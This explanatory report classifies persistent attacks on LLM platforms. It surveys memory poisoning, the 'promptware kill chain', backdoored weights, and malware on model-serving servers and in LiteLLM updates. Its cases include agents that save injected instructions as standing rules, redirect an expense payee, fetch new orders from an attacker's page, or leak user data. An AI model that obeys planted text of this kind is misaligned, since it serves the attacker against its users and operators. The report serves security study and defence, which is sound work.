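# Persistent compromise of LLM platforms: how attackers alter model outputs and how such attacks are classified

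## How an LLM service produces an answer, and what a persistent compromise of it is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies run these models as online services, which people use to answer questions, write software and summarize documents. Each service also relies on software that assembles the model's input, databases of stored text, gateways that forward traffic, and the servers and chips that everything runs on. Together with the model, these parts make up an LLM platform. In a persistent compromise of the platform's output, an attacker makes a lasting change to one or more of these parts, altering the answers users later receive.

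Someone who asks for a summary has usually not read the document, so they have little to check the answer against. Programs also act on model output. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes applications that turn a model's output into a command and run it without human supervision. The evidence on such attacks ranges from actual intrusions, to output changes that researchers produced in a laboratory, to scenarios that combine the two. A documented intrusion does not by itself show that anyone's answers changed.

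### From request to answer

Suppose an employee attaches a quarterly report in the company's assistant and asks for a summary. The request goes first to an application, perhaps through a gateway. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, describes the application as an intermediary that converts the user's input into a query, obtains the model's response, processes it and presents the result.

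The employee's words are only a small part of that query. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the company's coding assistant first prepares textual instructions, called the prompt, and then sends it to the model for a response, a step known as inference. OpenAI's server, rather than the user, builds the final prompt as a list of items. Each item has a role that sets how much weight its content should have. The roles, from most weight to least, are system, developer, user and assistant.

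In the running example, the prompt has four parts. The system prompt, *s*, holds the operator's standing instructions, such as an order to be concise. Memory, *m*, is whatever the platform has kept from earlier exchanges. The retrieved documents, *r*, include the quarterly report and anything else the application has looked up, a practice known as retrieval-augmented generation. The user's request is *u*. The assembly step, *T*, combines these parts and ends by applying a chat template, which, according to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, converts the messages into a single string in the model's input format. Software then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

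Next the model runs. Its weights, *θ*, are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and *F* is the computation that applies them. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, all chat models of this type work by continuing a sequence of tokens. At each step, *F* assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the software for its Claude models keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. A single model is so large that the calculation runs across tens of chips or more.

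Everything that happens to the text afterwards belongs to delivery, *G*. Filters may block part of the answer, the application may reformat it, and a gateway may carry it back to the employee's screen. The whole path, read from the inside out, is

y = G(F_θ(T(s, m, r, u)))

where *y* is the delivered answer. Because *F* draws tokens at random, *y* is one of many answers that the same request could have produced. Tampering therefore shows up as a shift in which answers are likely, and one odd summary proves little. Agents, which are systems that let a model use tools, go round the path several times for one task: the model's output triggers a search or a program, and the result returns to *T* as new input.

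Accidents at Anthropic show how much an LLM's answers depend on the parts around its weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding product, Claude Code, in March and April 2026 that users experienced as a loss of quality. One change added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter responses, and one evaluation fell by 3% when engineers tested the line's effect. Another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The third lowered the default amount of reasoning. The company's API and inference layer were unaffected, so the problem was in what Claude Code sent to the model.

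The incidents of August and September 2025 occurred deeper in the serving system. A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change in load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had reached the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic deployed the routing fix about a month after the error began. Its regular evaluations had not captured the degradation, and the first complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Neither episode involved an attack, and both accounts are the company's own. They show that an operator can serve altered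 answers for weeks without knowing why.

### Four terms from computer security

Security specialists classify harm by which of three properties it damages. US law, as printed in govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and availability as timely and reliable access. An altered summary is a failure of integrity, specifically *output integrity*, the property that users receive the answer the operator's intended system would have produced.

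One definition in the NIST glossary describes malware as software or firmware (low-level software stored inside a device) intended to perform an unauthorised process that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A sentence planted in a document store is neither software nor firmware, so this definition does not cover it, even when the sentence changes what users read.

A threat model is a defender's set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST's scheme for generative AI, for instance, distinguishes an attacker who can only send queries from one who can edit documents the model will process, insert training data or modify the weights. An attacker's knowledge ranges from almost none to complete, including the weights.

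Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve the application, and the model follows it. This is *indirect* injection, because the attacker only writes something that the system later processes. In *direct* injection, the attacker is the user. The weakness comes from how *T* and *F* fit together. *T* flattens everything into one sequence, the model only predicts the next token, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between the operator's instructions and the contents of a CV. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, as programmers did with SQL injection,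 an older attack that inserts commands into database queries. NIST cites research in which indirect injection made systems produce arbitrarily incorrect summaries.

### Three conditions

Existing definitions each cover half of the subject. An integrity violation, for NIST, is an attack that forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives and to produce output that suits the attacker. The definition sets no minimum duration, so a single bad answer qualifies. MITRE, the US non-profit organisation behind a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, defines persistence as the techniques by which intruders keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. That definition covers duration and leaves open what the intruder does with the access. A persistent output compromise needs both halves, and it exists when three conditions hold:

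1. *Control*: an attacker controls part of the platform's state.
2. *Persistence*: that control outlasts the request in which the attacker gained it.
3. *Effect*: it changes later answers.

The platform's state is everything in the formula except *u*, which is new with each request. It includes the system prompt, the memory, the document store, the weights, the code and settings that carry out *T*, *F* and *G*, and the machines that run them. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, use similar categories, which are learned models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. An attacker might replace *θ* with slightly different weights *θ′*, or *G* with a version *G′* that edits answers before they are returned. The effect condition holds if, for at least some later requests, the likely answers differ from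 those of the system that the operator meant to run, so a change that affects only summaries about one company is enough.

"Control" here is broader than MITRE's "access". An attacker who plants a false entry in an assistant's memory and never returns has no access left, but the entry is still the attacker's work and still feeds into *T*. The standard of comparison is the system the operator intended, not the truth, so a tampered answer may be accurate and an answer can be wrong without tampering.

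A public web page with hidden instructions can mislead every assistant that fetches it for as long as the page stays up. This does not count as a persistent compromise of the platform, because the page lies outside the platform and so does not meet the control condition. The same text does count once the platform copies the page into its own document store or memory.

### How long a compromise lasts

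A useful way to grade the persistence of a compromise is by which events it survives, from the everyday to the drastic. In the table, a "clean image" is a trusted copy of a server's software that administrators use to reinstall the machine.

| Event | What can survive it | What it normally removes |
|---|---|---|
| Next request | Text in the history of the current conversation | An instruction confined to a single request |
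| New session | An entry in saved memory; a document in a shared store | Text in the old conversation's history |
| Restart of the server | A program set to start with the machine; an altered settings file | Code that exists only in working memory |
| Rebuild from a clean image | Tampered firmware; altered weights that the server loads from separate storage | Changes on the server's own disk |
| Replacement of hardware | Weights, documents and accounts that the operator carries over to the new machine | Tampered firmware and chips |

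Most of these steps have counterparts in ordinary intrusions. MITRE's definition of persistence mentions restarts, and *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework*, a blog post from the security company Tripwire, adds that some footholds remain even after a machine is re-imaged.

The scale counts the events a compromise survives and is a poor guide to the attacker's skill. An attacker can plant a false sentence in a document store without writing code or gaining access to a server, yet the sentence can survive all five events because the operator copies the store to each new machine. A program that rewrites answers from a server's working memory may take far more expertise to install and still disappear at the first restart. Whether changing passwords helps does not depend on a compromise's place on the scale. It locks out an intruder who relies on a stolen login, whatever that login gives access to, but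 does not remove planted text or restore altered weights.

A compromise of a model may also have to survive further training, an interruption that ordinary software does not undergo. Operators often fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more for their own purpose. This may not remove hidden behaviour. NIST cites experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, and others in which they survived additional safety training.

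### Applying the definition

A one-off jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around the limits on what a model may produce, meets none of the three conditions. The attacker supplies *u* but does not change the platform's state, nothing remains after the answer, and the next user sees no difference. If the attacker continues the conversation, the jailbreak stays in its history and can affect later replies. That reaches the lowest step of the scale, but only the attacker receives altered answers.

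An ordinary factual error is not a persistent compromise, however often it recurs, because no attacker is involved and the control condition is not met. Anthropic's bugs are harder to classify. They lasted for weeks and changed many people's answers, so they would have met the other two conditions if someone had planted them. Users could hardly have distinguished them from an attack by looking at the answers, so classifying such an event requires evidence about its cause.

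Stealing a model's weights is serious, but it is not a persistent compromise. The thief has a copy of *θ*, while the original keeps producing the same answers, so there is neither control nor effect. NIST classifies unauthorised access to weights as a privacy compromise, meaning a breach of confidentiality. The theft may still point to a worse problem, because an intruder who could read the weights file may also be able to overwrite it. An intruder who still has that ability meets the control and persistence conditions and lacks only the effect.

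A cryptocurrency miner on a model server is a similar case. The miner, a program that uses stolen computing time to earn digital money, runs on the platform's own machine and may well survive a restart, so it meets the control and persistence conditions. It fails the effect condition as long as it only consumes processing power, because users then get the same answers more slowly, which is a loss of availability. Attackers have put miners on such servers, and those cases prove that attackers can gain a foothold but don't show any altered output.

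A backdoor trained into a model before deployment meets all three conditions, even though the attacker doesn't need to break into the platform. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, or publishes a tampered model for others to adopt, so that a particular word or phrase in the input triggers hidden behaviour. NIST mentions work in which poisoned training made a model summarise incorrectly whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Control begins when the operator puts the model into service, because the attacker's choices are then part of *θ*. Persistence is about as strong as it can be, because every restart, rebuild and new machine loads the same file. The effect is intermittent, because the altered weights change the answer only when a request contains the trigger.

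### An early proposal: hidden software that rewrites text

The idea of concealed software that quietly spoils what an organisation reads predates the field evidence on attacks against LLM platforms. *Killer Apps* (Feldman, Dant and Foulds, 2024) proposed it as a new class of "AI weapons", inspired by the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* of January 1944. In that manual, the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, encouraged people in enemy territory to hinder the authorities through small acts of apparent incompetence. Telephone operators were to be unhelpful and middle managers were to insist on every rule, so that delays would add up without any single act looking like an attack.

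Feldman and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 summarised passages of the manual and asked how AI programs working invisibly in computer systems could disrupt an organisation. Its suggestions included misrouting documents, adding steps to approval processes and subtly changing the wording of important emails. Feldman and colleagues built their threat model on the last of these. The attacker sits between sender and recipient, as a "man in the middle", and uses an LLM to alter messages as they pass. The malware is meant to stay hidden for as long as possible while remote operators adjust its behaviour to events, and stealing information is not its main purpose. They expected people to stay in charge, because a weapon acting alone might hit the side that launched it. They also imagined a version that keeps two copies of each email, so that the author still sees the original while others see the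 altered text.

Their tests were much narrower. GPT-4 rewrote a real business email on instruction, and it made the comments in a working program harder to follow without changing what the program did. They assumed the intruder was already in the network, and they supported the claim that victims would mistake the damage for everyday disorganisation only with argument and worked examples. They also said they knew of no case where anyone had done such a thing deliberately. In this report's terms, they assumed control and persistence and demonstrated the means of producing an effect.

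Their scenario also differs from a compromised LLM platform in that the LLM is the attacker's tool and the victim is an ordinary email system. If the attacker places the same rewriting step inside *G*, the victim becomes the LLM service, and the text that changes is its answer.

A year later, Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described a similar danger as already under way. They wrote that attackers were shifting from goals such as wider network access towards manipulating what AI systems produce. The real attacks in their survey better fit the older goals. In one, a counterfeit component of the PyTorch machine-learning library collected usernames and files from the machines that installed it. In another, malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face exploited a flaw that let them run the attacker's code.

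## Planted instructions that persist in memory and stored documents

The attacks in Smith and Ingram's survey ran an attacker's code on someone's machine. An attacker can also change an assistant's answers for weeks without running any code, by planting a sentence in the saved memory *m* or the retrieved documents *r*, which the assistant uses in later answers. This changes neither the weights nor the code, so inspecting either one reveals nothing wrong.

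*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose expense records name Northstar Travel as the firm to reimburse. During one session, an AI agent reads an imported note saying that future expense summaries should name Harbor Clearing, and saves the instruction as a standing rule. The note then disappears, but when the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent delivers a complete document with Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

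Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two operations. After session *t*, whose full record is *τ*ₜ, the system updates its memory *M*:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before it starts on a new request *x*ₜ, it fetches whatever seems relevant and places it in front of the request:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The attacker only needs the agent to read their text once, in an email or on a web page, because what the agent reads becomes part of *τ*ₜ. The attacker controls neither the writing step *U* nor the reading step *ρ*, and *U* may copy the text word for word, paraphrase it or drop it. Whatever *U* stores can return in any later session without further effort from the attacker.

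### The promptware kill chain

Security specialists often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a series of stages that defenders can try to interrupt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to promptware, its term for prompts that behave like malware. Such a prompt, which may be text, an image or audio, manipulates an application's LLM into misusing the application's data, permissions and tools. The definition excludes conventional exploits, such as those that corrupt a program's working memory, even in programs that contain an LLM.

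| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | An assistant reads a calendar invitation with instructions in its title |
| Privilege escalation | The model sets aside its safety training or the operator's rules (jailbreaking) | The text gives the model a role in which a forbidden action seems legitimate |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which files, tools and accounts it can reach | A prompt probes an unfamiliar application and chooses its next step from the result |
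| Persistence | The text lodges in memory or in stored documents | An assistant saves an instruction from a web page as a memory |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | ChatGPT reads updated orders from a public web page |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications, devices or people | An email assistant copies the text into messages that it drafts |
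| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The application leaks data, transfers money or runs a program |

Attackers can skip or merge stages. Command and control is the only stage that requires persistence, because an attacker cannot keep controlling an assistant if it does not retain the planted instructions. Reconnaissance comes later than in a conventional intrusion, where attackers usually study the target before they enter.

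Brodt and colleagues trace 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 through these stages. They call the cases prominent and documented but give no rule for selecting them, and most are demonstrations by security researchers. Their table lists persistence in none of the 3 cases from 2023, 5 of the 12 from 2024, and 12 of the 21 since then. (Their text also gives six for 2024.) The rise shows that researchers have found more ways to make planted text last, but not how common such attacks are, because the cases are not a representative sample.

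None of the 17 persistent cases on the list has an altered answer as its listed outcome; the most common outcome is data theft. The cases that do list a manipulated response, such as hidden web text that misled ChatGPT's search tool in December 2024, have no persistence stage. In a few more cases, something other than the text maintained the attacker's access. For instance, a prompt led the coding agent Devin to run a program, and ordinary malware then kept the attacker's access. Brodt and colleagues place that kind of persistence outside the prompt layer.

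### Text that returns sometimes, and text that returns every time

In *retrieval-dependent* persistence, the planted text is in a document, email or calendar entry and takes effect only if the application fetches that item. Nine of the 17 cases fit this category. In one, published by Nassi, Cohen and Yair in August 2025, the instructions were in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. They reached Google Assistant only when the user asked about upcoming events, and the assistant later opened a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

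In six cases, persistence is *retrieval-independent*, meaning that the planted text sits in memory that the application loads into every conversation. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT read a web page whose hidden instructions made it save a new memory. Each new conversation then began with a command to fetch further instructions from a public page, which Rehberger could edit to give ChatGPT new tasks at any time. The demonstration ended with ChatGPT leaking the user's data.

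Brodt and colleagues write that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees that a planted instruction will reactivate, while dependence on retrieval makes reactivation probabilistic. The guarantee covers only loading, since the model may still ignore the instruction. Persistence in "memory" can take either form, because many agent memory systems search their entries for relevant ones, as a document store does. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a clearer distinction between state that a system loads by default and state that it loads only after a search, a file access or a tool call.

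Yang and colleagues tested how this difference affects an attack by planting one piece of text early in sequences of up to 60 sessions. With four of the five memory systems, the agent followed the text less often as the sessions went by. With Letta, which keeps a core memory in constant view, the rate stayed at about 15% of tasks. But when they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent using Letta never followed the text, probably because the system no longer promoted it to the core. Constant loading helps an attacker only if the text first passes the stricter selection for core memory.

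Planted instructions in both memories and stored documents can survive a restart, a rebuild and even new hardware. Operators keep memories and documents in databases separate from the serving software so that routine maintenance does not destroy them. A restart clears the server's working memory, but the server then reconnects to the same database. Rebuilding from a clean image restores the operator's programs but does not overwrite customers' documents, including any planted ones. Restoring the database from a backup helps only if the backup is older than the planting. One of the 17 cases, the Reprompt attack on Microsoft's Copilot, is much less persistent because its text lasted only as long as the session.

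Many of the retrieval-dependent cases involve an inbox or workspace. When an assistant searches the inbox or workspace as its own document store, that store is part of the platform's state, so text planted there meets the control condition.

### How often planted text takes effect

Suppose an application retrieves a poisoned document for 2% of queries, and the model obeys it 30% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. The chance that a given query activates the text is

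0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006

so 500 queries produce an expected 500 × 0.006 = 3 activations. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A text that fails 994 times in 1,000 is therefore very likely to succeed somewhere in a busy system.

The 95% chance of at least one activation depends on the activations being independent, although the expected number does not. Suppose a model either always obeys a particular wording or never does, and the attacker has a 30% chance of having found a wording that works. With about ten retrievals, the expected number of activations is still 3, but the attacker now has a 30% chance of about ten altered answers and a 70% chance of none. Retrievals can also cluster, since a document about travel refunds may come up daily in one department and never in another.

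Yang and colleagues' results are clustered in this way. In a simpler test with Letta, where each run stayed within one type of work, the agent followed the planted text in 15% of later tasks. If the tasks had been independent, even the shortest runs, which had two tasks after the planting, would have had a 28% chance of at least one successful attack. Only 17% of runs had any, so the successes were concentrated in a few of them.

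Copying can also change the expected number. An agent that follows planted text may save a record of what it did, and that record can include the text. In the memory system A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals that contained planted text included such a copy. Each activation can then make the next more likely. Harmless entries make activation less likely because they compete with the planted text for retrieval.

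### What the laboratory tests found

Measured rates are mostly far higher than 0.6%, though they depend heavily on the conditions. Yang and colleagues gave an agent 93 sequences of related tasks and appended one malicious instruction to something it read in the first task. Depending on which memory system the agent used, the system returned the text in 33% to 90% of later tasks. The agent then acted on it in roughly a quarter of those tasks with four systems and in 14% with the fifth, Mem0. In the test that began with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed several types of work, the planted text affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks. That test is probably the better guide to an assistant in long use. Even there the attack was not negligible, because with the system Memora it affected 5% of tasks but at least one task in 45% of runs.

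The attacker's initial access matters just as much. In some early experiments, the attacker wrote directly into the memory store. In another, called MINJA, the attacker sent ordinary queries to the agent and succeeded more than 70% of the time. Those conditions were idealised, according to a January 2026 paper cited in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, argue that an outsider would normally have neither kind of access. Their attacker only sends emails, such as one that falsely announces a colleague's new address. Across five agents and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content, and it influenced later behaviour about 60% of the time.

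Wang and colleagues removed the malicious content before each new session, so that only the agent's memory could carry it over. In 288 test cases run on four combinations of agent and model, rules the agent had kept from outside content redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions. In about 56% of episodes, the agent also completed its task without visibly odd behavior, which leaves a user little reason to check the result. The test design inflates the danger because the user's task in the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which few real requests do.

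Xie and colleagues tested planted text in 486 cases on five models, ending the first session and discarding its history before starting the next. The models wrote the text to lasting storage in 77% of cases, a later session loaded it in 86% of those, and the loaded text changed the outcome 65% of the time. Overall, 42% of attempts succeeded, but the rate varied widely with the kind of text. Planted facts succeeded in 74% of attempts, instructions to take or redirect an action in 36%, and attempts to change the agent's preferences in 7%.

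Agents that save and retrieve freely also do better at long tasks, so designers cannot simply make memory more selective. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies this as a tension built into agent memory. Filters that inspect text before it is stored help against crude attacks, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that they perform much worse against subtler ones, such as entries that lie dormant until a particular context triggers them.

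### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

The best-documented real-world evidence comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives the hidden instruction as if the user had typed it.

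Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available, and their advertising promised a "presence in AI memory".

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It demonstrated the storage step with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories. Its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The evidence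 therefore shows widespread attempts to gain control and persistence, but not how much they affected answers. Xie and colleagues' figure of 7% for planted preferences is a reason to doubt that effect, because "trust this company" is closer to a preference than to a fact, although they tested different systems.

Criminals have planted text as well. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Socket uncovered in May 2026. More than 34 malicious software packages posed as developer tools and stole cryptocurrency wallets and login credentials. They also planted instructions in two kinds of project file, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, from which coding assistants take standing instructions. An instruction in these files can persist without depending on a search. The report does not measure any change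 in the assistants' answers.

Such cases still seem to be uncommon. In November 2026, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers were demonstrating memory poisoning more than attackers were using it. He expected attackers to adopt it as a quiet form of persistence, since no malicious process has to keep running. This also makes successful attacks hard to notice, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

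### Is a planted prompt malware?

Brodt and colleagues' argument for the word "malware" can be set out in four premises:

1. An LLM reads instructions and data as one sequence, so text can direct it much as code directs an interpreter.
2. Applications give the model permissions and tools, so whoever directs the model can steal data, spy on users or run programs.
3. Planted text can persist, receive new orders and spread, as malware does.
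4. Whether something is malware depends on what it does, whatever language it is written in.

The published cases support the first three fairly well. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, which Brodt and colleagues leave largely implicit. Their best support for it is a comparison with script injection, in which attackers insert malicious code in languages such as JavaScript. A script is also text that does nothing until an interpreter runs it, and security specialists readily call malicious scripts malware. However, the NIST glossary's definition of malware requires software or firmware. Brodt and colleagues are also inconsistent, calling promptware a class of malware in some places and a mechanism for delivering or executing malware in others. The second description fits the Devin case, where the prompt mainly served to bring in an ordinary malicious program, whereas in Rehberger's demonstration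 the text itself produced the malicious behavior.

The label "malware" fits planted facts least well. A memory entry that gives a false email address contains no instruction, and the model uses it as information. Yet facts were the most effective kind of text in Xie and colleagues' tests, and a false fact in memory can meet all three conditions of a persistent compromise. Calling planted text malware would draw attention to commands and away from facts, which may change the most answers.

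A model may obey a planted instruction one day and ignore it the next, so one objection to the term "promptware" is that the text does not run reliably, as a program does. Brodt and colleagues accept this, and their comparison with other injection attacks lists promptware as the only non-deterministic type. They use the term anyway because promptware shares the more important features of script injection: it takes over an application from within, can affect many parties and can end with the attacker's code running on the machine. Persistence strengthens their case, since text that stays in place has many chances to work. But an attacker who needs one particular answer to change on one particular day still cannot count on planted text, and clustering means that even many queries may produce nothing.

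Another objection is that one user's poisoned memory is not a compromised platform, because everyone else still receives normal answers. In an article for Lawfare, also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) write that persistent promptware "compromises the LLM application for good" and point to its ability to spread. Their example is an experimental worm that instructs an email assistant to copy the malicious text into the messages it drafts, so that the recipients' assistants pick it up. "For good" is too strong, since several assistants let users inspect and delete saved memories. Spreading is also not common enough to support their argument. Lateral movement occurs in 11 of the 36 cases, but in four of them the attack only exploited the assistant's existing permissions to reach further. Three cases combined persistence with text that copied itself onward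 through email or code repositories.

The objection is right that the two attacks differ in scale. A false entry in one person's memory changes the answers of that person's assistant, while the same sentence in a store that a whole company searches can change the answers given to everyone who asks about that subject. Both are persistent compromises of output, because the attacker controls part of the state from which the platform builds its answers. Even the smaller one can harm people who never used the assistant. In Wang and colleagues' example, a falsified expense summary that starts with one agent's memory may leave the firm Northstar Travel unpaid.

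## Malware and unauthorised changes on the servers that run models

An intruder who controls the server can change what the model receives and what the user gets back. Unlike an attacker who plants a sentence, the intruder doesn't need the application to retrieve it or the model to follow it. In 2026, criminals broke into thousands of servers that run LLM software. Investigators found cryptocurrency miners, stolen passwords and hijacked model accounts, but reported no altered answers. The clearest case of altered answers came in May 2025, from an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. It involved no malware.

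### What control of a server permits

Three programs recur in these incidents. Ollama runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an organisation's own hardware. OpenWebUI provides a chat page for such models. LiteLLM is a gateway that holds an organisation's secret keys for several AI providers and forwards each request to one of those providers.

A single request to an Ollama server can change the system prompt or the chat template. The request creates a new model from an existing one, with the sender's choice of instructions, template and name. Ollama requires no login by default (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026, *OllamaDrama*), so anyone who can reach the server could give an altered model a familiar name without changing the weights *θ*. Users who selected that name would then get answers shaped by the attacker's instructions.

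An attacker who controls a gateway can also choose which model answers requests. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two flaws, since fixed, that the security company Check Point found in the LiteLLM gateway. One let any account holder change the gateway's core configuration, replace the administrator's credentials and run outside code on the server. The other let any user redirect requests to their own server. Check Point was concerned that this server could capture the organisation's keys, but it could also answer the requests with a different model or with text the attacker wrote.

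Code that runs inside the gateway or the serving program can edit an answer just before delivery, which replaces *G* with *G′*. It may also be able to delete the logs the operator would need to work out what users saw. However, malware on a company's gateway cannot alter weights that an outside provider keeps on its own machines.

### Break-ins through exposed services

The largest known campaign uses a program called PoeLLM. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports findings from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, that PoeLLM has infected a cumulative total of more than 3,400 servers since April 2026. Most of these servers appear to run outdated LLM software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Clubic's *Pour piloter son malware, ce pirate a caché les adresses* (2026) reports peaks of just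 over 800 active machines in a day.

The attackers scan the internet for vulnerable services and send a request that makes the server download the malware. They probably attacked LiteLLM through a flaw for which a fix had been available since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026). Lumen did not explain how the attackers got into the Ollama servers.

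Infected machines find their controller through a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub. The malware takes four words from fixed positions in the poem and converts them into the four numbers of the controller's internet address. The operator has edited the poem 11 times, each time moving the botnet to a new controller. The malware is not promptware, because an ordinary program reads the poem. Editing the poem lets the attacker keep control when defenders block an address, but Help Net Security does not describe how the malware survives a restart.

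The motive appears to be money. PoeLLM installs two cryptocurrency miners and uses infected machines to find more victims. The victims include hundreds of servers that run a PDF converter or a software development tool, so the attackers were not choosing servers because they ran language models. PoeLLM also gives its operator a remote shell for typing commands on the infected machine. The operator could use it to edit a system prompt, but no report describes anyone doing so.

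The internet company Akamai caught a different program, a remote-access trojan, on an Ollama honeypot (a decoy server set up to attract attackers). This kind of trojan gives an intruder continuing control of a machine. The attacker got in through the function for creating models. One request told the AI to download and run an installer, and another put a command in the chat template. The attacker used settings that shape a model's answers, but only to run code.

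The trojan mines cryptocurrency, using up to half the processor's capacity, and can run any command that the Ollama program could. A scheduled task relaunches it every 15 minutes if it stops. The task relies on a copy in the machine's working memory, which a restart erases, so the task alone would not bring the trojan back after a restart. Akamai tells victims to look for other persistence mechanisms. The honeypot had no users, so the attack could not have changed anyone's answers.

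TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that researchers at Cybernews found 98 OpenWebUI servers without authentication. Intruders had compromised 45 of them. Another 33 had configuration conflicts and system errors, which intruders may or may not have caused, and only 11 were working normally. The malware mined cryptocurrency, stole credentials and messaged its developer whenever it took over another server. Some infected servers stayed online for more than a year, probably because nobody was maintaining them. TechRadar does not describe any particular technique for surviving restarts or clean-ups, or mention altered conversations.

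### Malware inside LiteLLM's own updates

In March and October 2026, attackers added malware to the LiteLLM software, and operators installed it as a normal update. The attackers did not need to look for exposed servers.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that in the first attack, on 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available on PyPI, the public store for Python software, for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the same environment as the company's publishing credentials. The exact route is unproven, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that sampled build logs from the days before the attack show a clean version of Trivy.

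The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. Trend Micro also found a persistent backdoor and tools for spreading to neighbouring machines. The backdoor was a system service that kept checking for further programs to install, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

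Both versions carried the malicious code in the file that runs the LiteLLM gateway, the program that passes prompts to models and answers back to users. Code there is well placed to rewrite that text, but none of the published analyses describes any rewriting.

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images (ready-to-run packages of its software), which lets users check where a release came from. On 21 October, the company's release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). The signature was genuine, but it offered no protection because the attacker controlled the process that produced it.

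Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives LiteLLM's initial explanation. The attacker apparently entered LiteLLM's own internet-facing gateway and found engineers' access tokens in its logs. The attacker used three engineers' accounts to alter the release process, approve the change and delete the records. LiteLLM has since said some of its early statements were inaccurate, so these details may be wrong.

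The malicious version was on PyPI for under two hours and in the container images for about two and a half hours. Its code ran whenever Python started, so it survived a restart. It could also survive a rebuild, because an operator who rebuilt a server from the newest image during those hours would have reinstalled it.

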